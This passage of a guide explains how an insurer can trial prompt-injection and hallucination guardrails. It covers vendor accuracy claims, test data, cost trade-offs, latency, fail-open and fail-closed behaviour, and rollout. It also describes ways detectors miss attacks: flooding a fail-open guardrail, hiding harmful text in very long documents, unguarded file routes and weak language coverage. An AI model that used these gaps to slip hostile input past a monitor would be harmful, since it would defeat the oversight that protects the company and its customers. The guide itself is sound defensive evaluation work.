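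2. Collect harmless text from the real application.
3. Collect attacks and unsupported answers that the vendors have not seen.
4. Set each product's threshold on one part of this data and score it on another.
5. Measure speed at peak load, then make things fail on purpose.
6. Follow test events into the SIEM.
7. Run the best product in shadow mode, which records its verdicts on live traffic without acting on them.
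8. Start enforcing in stages.

### Reading a vendor's figures

Lakera Guard is a commercial injection detector that now belongs to Check Point, which calls it Check Point AI Guardrails. Published figures for it come from Lakera's guide to running a trial, Lakera's announcement of a 2025 release, the current manual (Check Point's *Guard API Endpoint*), and other researchers' tests that Goehausen and Sousa collected for their rival product, Gate AI:

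| Figure | Source | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| FPR of about 0.1% | Lakera's trial guide | The customer's own live data |
| FPR "as low as 0.1-0.2%" | Lakera's announcement | After tuning to the customer's data |
| FPR below 0.5% | Check Point | Typical customers, at production scale, after calibration |
| FPR of 12.4% and 17.4% | Goehausen and Sousa | Two public sets of harmless prompts meant to provoke false alarms |
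| Under 150 ms | Lakera's trial guide | "Typical" requests on a connection that is already open |
| Under 40 ms; under about 200 ms | Lakera's announcement | Short prompts; book-length ones |
| 140 ms on average, from 51 to 305 ms | Goehausen and Sousa | Six tests by other researchers, with no percentiles |

These figures don't necessarily contradict each other, but they would lead to very different budgets for reviewing false alarms. None of the three low FPRs is reported with a catch rate, and almost any detector can reach 0.1% if its threshold is high enough.

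Check Point warns that accuracy measured on a small or untuned set-up is not representative. That is probably true, but it also lets a vendor blame any bad trial result on a lack of tuning. To prevent this, the insurer can let the vendor tune the product first, then score it on data the vendor has never had.

Vendors' accounts of their rivals' results also need checking. Goehausen and Sousa attribute the 0.1–0.2% figure to an internal benchmark for content moderation, but Lakera's announcement attributes it to tuning for each customer and uses that benchmark for a different claim. A catch rate and an FPR also have to come from the same threshold. Goehausen and Sousa's own product, Gate AI, has a catch rate of 95.4% at an FPR of 1.0% and 98.9% at an FPR of 4.2%, so combining the 98.9% with the 1.0% would overstate its performance.

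A reported speed should come with at least a text length, a percentile and a type of hardware. Agent Security Index lists a claim by Lasso Security that its new engine takes under five milliseconds per decision on ordinary processors. That may well be true for a one-line question, but the insurer needs to know how long the engine takes on a ten-page repair report and how many attacks it catches at that speed.

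Independent timings can also make guardrails look faster than they would be in use. For *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, Artificial Analysis sent one request at a time to models on B200-class graphics cards, which are much faster than the A100, and discarded the first 20 results. It timed most models on the server itself, but OpenAI's moderation service over the internet. The timings therefore exclude queues for every model and network time for all but OpenAI's. Artificial Analysis ran the benchmark in partnership with NVIDIA, which makes some of the models, though it says it did the analysis independently. The test covered harmful prompts, so it does not measure performance on injections.

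### Limits for each inspection point

Besides the 82% catch rate for payment attacks, the insurer's limits should cover the number of flags its staff can review and where customers' data may go. Speed and failure need a separate limit at each inspection point. These are invented examples:

| Inspection point | Slowest acceptable p99 | If the check does not answer |
|---|---|---|
| Handler's prompt | 300 ms | Continue, with payments switched off |
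| Claim document | 2 seconds | Withhold the document |
| Tool result | 300 ms | Withhold the result |
| Payment call | 1 minute | Stop the payment |
| Final answer | 1 second | Show it, marked "not checked" |

If the guardrail fails, letting the prompt through unchecked is tolerable here because the assistant can't pay anyone until the check is working again. Letting a claim document through is riskier, since a planted instruction would stay in the conversation after the guardrail recovered. A hospital would probably withhold an unchecked answer about a dose.

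### Building the test data

**Harmless text.** Supporting an FPR claim of 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless items, which should come from every team that uses the assistant. Phishing reports, invoices with payment instructions and other harmless text that looks suspicious should form a separate set. This set should also include the IT department's prompts, because Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that guardrails often misclassified harmless code review requests.

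The two sets need separate scores. Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of ordinary text and 20% of suspicious-looking text, and suspicious-looking text makes up 1% of live traffic. Its FPR in live use would be about 0.3%. If half the test items came from the suspicious-looking set, the measured FPR would be about 10%, and the insurer might reject a good product.

Some false alarms come from the way the insurer connects the product. According to Lakera, the most common cause is software that sends the developer's instructions as if the user had written them, which makes them look like an injection. Check Point warns that its default policy is deliberately strict and will probably flag too much for live use. If a product flags a fifth of all traffic on the first morning, an engineer should check the set-up before concluding that the detector is at fault.

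**Attacks.** Lakera's trial guide suggests public attack datasets, which are convenient, but Goehausen and Sousa think several popular ones are almost certainly in the training data of the models underlying modern detectors, including their own detector. Scores usually fall on unfamiliar sources, as Fomin found by leaving out one dataset at a time. The insurer's security testers should therefore write new attacks and plant them in copies of real repair reports, emails and database records. Gate AI's makers acknowledge that their tests contain too few legal, clinical and financial documents, the kinds an insurer handles.

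Public datasets also contain wrong labels. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), a paper on the guard model of that name, found harmless prompts that an English benchmark had labelled harmful, which made the model appear to miss more than it did. The paper judged the prompts by the model's own rules, so its corrections may be too generous to the model. In the insurer's trial, two people should label each item without seeing any product's verdict.

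**Unsupported answers.** Invented errors are too easy to detect, so the test should use errors the assistant makes itself. If it answers 2,000 real questions and 9.3% of the answers contain something unsupported, the insurer will have about 186 hallucinations to test with. Labelling is slow because people have to read all 2,000 answers.

The insurer needs to divide the data into three parts: one for the vendor to tune on, one for setting thresholds and one for the final score. Check Point's *AI Guardrails Integration Guide* says about 6,000 representative items are usually enough for calibration. All the reports from one builder should go into the same part, because they probably share a template that a detector could learn. Goehausen and Sousa use software to group texts that overlap by about 80% or more, though they concede it misses heavily reworded copies.

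Testing a cloud service means sending the vendor the test data. The insurer should send the final part only once, at the end, under an agreement that bars the vendor from training on it.

### Choosing between two detectors

Suppose an American company handles 200,000 requests a day, of which 20 are attacks, and each missed attack costs $2,000. Detector A catches 55% of attacks at an FPR of 0.2%, and B catches 80% at 0.5%. (All these figures are invented.)

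| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed a day | 9 | 4 |
| False alarms a day | 400 | 1,000 |
| Daily cost if a false alarm costs $0.50 | $18,200 | $8,500 |
| Daily cost if a false alarm costs $20 | $26,000 | $28,000 |

B prevents five more thefts a day, worth $10,000 in total, but raises 600 more false alarms, so it is cheaper as long as a false alarm costs less than $16.67. A log entry that somebody glances at might cost 50 cents, while a blocked customer who phones to complain could easily cost $20.

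A's lead of $2,000 in the last row is too small to rely on. If the company measured B's catch rate on 200 attacks, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 74% to 85%, and that range alone changes B's daily cost by about $4,400. The number of attacks is even less certain. With false alarms at $20, B is cheaper if there are more than 24 attacks a day. The company should repeat the calculation with several plausible numbers of attacks before it trusts the answer.

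Now suppose the company requires 99% of checks to finish within 200 ms, and the load test gives a p99 of 90 ms for A and 450 ms for B. B fails this requirement, even if false alarms cost only 50 cents each. At that price, the latency limit costs the company $9,700 a day, so there is good reason to ask who needs the 200 ms limit. If all the expensive attacks target payments, B could check payments, where a half-second delay does no harm, and A could check everything else.

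### Testing speed at the busiest hour

The insurer's million requests average 35 a second over an eight-hour day, but the busiest minutes might reach 100 a second. The test should replay real traffic, including the long documents, at that peak rate from the servers that will run the assistant.

The test program has to send each request at its scheduled time, even if the previous answer hasn't arrived. If it waits for each answer, a slow guardrail also slows the test, and the queue that users would have faced never forms. Requests that time out must count as slow ones, because leaving them out would make a product that drops its hardest requests appear to be the fastest. The engineers should then raise the request rate until the guardrail fails, to learn how much spare capacity it has and what happens to traffic afterwards.

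### Making the guardrail fail

**Time-outs and errors.** Similar products can behave in opposite ways when they fail. NeMo Guardrails can call detectors from other companies, and NVIDIA's instructions for CrowdStrike's detector describe it as failing open. NVIDIA's *Cisco AI Defense Integration* describes Cisco's detector as failing closed unless the developer changes a setting. Both wait up to 30 seconds by default, which is far too long for a claims handler with a customer on the phone.

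Product labels can mislead. Mend's *Error handling* describes the default mode as "fail-safe", but in this mode a request can continue after its check has crashed. The library records the crash in one field and the lack of enforcement in another, so a SIEM search that counts only enforcement would not distinguish a broken guardrail from one that found nothing to block.

The engineers should therefore cut the connection, delay the reply for a minute, return nonsense and let the password expire. They should then compare the result at each inspection point with the table of limits. They should test overload separately, because an attacker might flood a guardrail that fails open and then send the real attack.

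Some traffic may never reach the guardrail. API7's gateway, for example, does not apply guardrails to its file routes, whatever its fail-open setting. An insurer that uploaded repair reports through those routes would have to check them somewhere else. Sending a harmless test phrase through every route will reveal gaps like this.

**Very long inputs.** Chen, Wu and Hu (2026), in *LongGuard*, hid short harmful texts in harmless encyclopedia articles and tested 15 guardrail set-ups on inputs from about 250 to 32,000 words. On average, the catch rate fell by 50 percentage points between the shortest and longest inputs:

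| Guardrail | Caught at about 250 words | Caught at about 32,000 words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-SafeGuard 20B | 84% | 69% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B, strict setting | 88% | 33% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 66% | 15% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86% | 0.1% |

The share of harmless text that the guardrails passed hardly changed on average, so a test with only harmless documents would miss the drop in catch rate. Dilution by harmless text seems to be the main cause of that drop, because the catch rate fell by only 18 points when the researchers filled the whole input with copies of the harmful text. Splitting long inputs into pieces helped. At the greatest length, software couldn't read 40% of WildGuard's replies as a verdict.

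The study used harmful content, and prompt injections may behave differently. The insurer can test this by planting the same instruction at the start, middle or end of documents of 250, 2,000 and 10,000 words.

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (2026) tested whether guards for AI agents change their verdicts when the language changes. Nemotron 3 Nano 4B, a small NVIDIA model, changed 10.8% of its verdicts in Swahili and 11.1% in Amharic. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Qwen 3.8 27B showed no such shift in any group of languages. Turkish was harder than German or French for every guard, so customers who speak a widely used language can still get extra false alarms.

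Guardrails also differ in which languages they officially support. According to AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*, Bedrock's Classic tier supports only English, French and Spanish. If some of the insurer's customers write in Polish, the insurer should have a translator prepare a few hundred attacks and harmless messages in Polish, and score that set separately.

### From the test system to live traffic

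Before the guardrail goes live, the engineers should send perhaps 200 test events with known trace IDs through it, including some allowed requests and some time-outs. All 200 should reach the SIEM. An analyst who knows nothing about the test should then be able to trace one of the attacks to its source.

Shadow mode comes next, and its detections can be easy to miss. In Check Point's version, called Detect mode, the main "flagged" field is always false, and the real verdicts appear only in an optional breakdown. Software that logs only the main field would record no detections. Bedrock's version returns its findings in a trace, according to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*.

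Shadow mode can also hide delays. The Lakera plugin for Apache APISIX, a gateway, holds back the whole of a streamed answer when it is set to block. In alert mode, its equivalent of shadow mode, users see the answer as the model writes it if the buyer has also set the plugin to fail open. With those settings, users would first notice the delay when blocking began.

A few weeks of shadow mode give an excellent estimate of the false positive rate, provided people label a sample of the flags. They give a much weaker estimate of the catch rate, so the security testers should keep planting attacks. Shadow mode also can't show how the assistant performs when a guardrail removes a document it needs.

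Check Point suggests starting enforcement at the most lenient of its four sensitivity levels, and AWS suggests starting with less critical applications. The insurer could reasonably reverse AWS's advice and start with payments, because holding a suspicious payment for a person to review costs only about £15 and prevents the worst harm. It could then start replacing flagged documents, and finally start blocking handlers' prompts. Before each stage, the insurer should decide how many wrongly blocked requests would make it return to shadow mode.

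### Terms to secure before signing

A vendor's update can improve a detector for most customers but make it worse for one. The contract should require notice of model changes, perhaps 30 days, and let the insurer stay on the old version while it retests. It should also define "version". AWS's *Deploy your guardrail* describes a version as a snapshot of the customer's guardrail, but a snapshot of the settings would not necessarily freeze the detection model that AWS runs underneath. The insurer should ask AWS to state in writing whether it does.

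If a detector returns a raw score for every item, the insurer can try a new threshold on last month's traffic without running the detector again. AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* describes a newer service that returns scores between 0 and 1 for prompt attacks and leaves the action to the customer. Customers have no guardrail versions to track, which is convenient, but they also have no version number that might reveal a change. The insurer could send the same 500 test items every night and compare the scores, since a shift would show that something had changed even if the vendor hadn't announced it.

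**Data location.** Check Point's cloud service stores data in the EU, the US or Singapore and keeps it for the length of the subscription plus three months, according to Check Point (2026). Google Cloud's *Data residency and endpoints* warns that its Model Armor guardrail may screen data in another jurisdiction if it has no local endpoint. Location can also limit which features a customer gets. In London, AWS offers the Standard tier for its other checks but not for its groundedness check, so a British insurer that has promised to keep data in the UK would have to use the stricter Classic version of that check.

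**Continuity.** Larger companies have bought many of the specialist firms. Check Point bought Lakera, F5 owns CalypsoAI, and SentinelOne owns Prompt Security. In September 2026, Harvey, which makes AI for lawyers, announced that it had bought Guardrails AI and that the team would work on Harvey's own products (Harvey, 2026). The announcement does not cover what will happen to existing users of Guardrails AI's open-source framework, which is downloaded more than 250,000 times a month.

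A month earlier, Guardrails AI had shut down the servers on which it ran some detectors for its users, who then had to run the models themselves or set up their own server. LLM Guard was archived after Palo Alto Networks bought its maker, Protect AI, according to *LLM Guard Is Archived*, which Ben wrote for a competing product. Cankurt's *LLM Guard* adds that its models are no longer maintained either and that the last release was in May 2025. Those models probably include the ProtectAI detector in Shire and Kim's tests, so a buyer who chose it for its catch rate would get no updates to protect against new kinds of attack.

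A contract can require a year's notice before the service closes, require the return of all logs, and grant the right to keep running the last version, though it can't stop a takeover.

### Self-hosting or a cloud service?

| | Self-hosted | Cloud service |
|---|---|---|
| Model updates | The insurer decides when to install them | The vendor decides, unless the contract limits it |
| Customers' data | Can stay on the insurer's servers | Goes to the vendor, in an agreed region |
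| Raw scores | Available from most open-weight classifiers | Only if the vendor provides them |
| If the vendor closes | The software keeps running but gets no updates | The checks stop |
| Peak traffic | The insurer needs enough hardware for the busiest hour | The vendor supplies it, up to the customer's limit |
| Faults | The insurer's engineers repair them, at night too | The vendor repairs them, but the insurer still needs a fallback |

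Some vendors offer both. Check Point's *Self-hosting AI Guardrails* describes containers (packaged copies of the software) that a customer can fix at one version and run without an internet connection. A nightly release is also available, but a company that installed it automatically would lose most of the benefit of self-hosting. Some self-hosted products still send data to the vendor. Trend Micro's version sends the scan results, though not the text, and those results would still reveal when somebody attacked the insurer.

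Self-hosting is probably the better choice for an insurer that has medical histories in its claim files and engineers who already run graphics cards. A small firm without such engineers would be safer with a cloud service than with a detector that nobody updates. Either firm should keep its test data and add new attacks and harmless documents, because it will need to repeat the trial whenever the detector or the assistant's own model changes.
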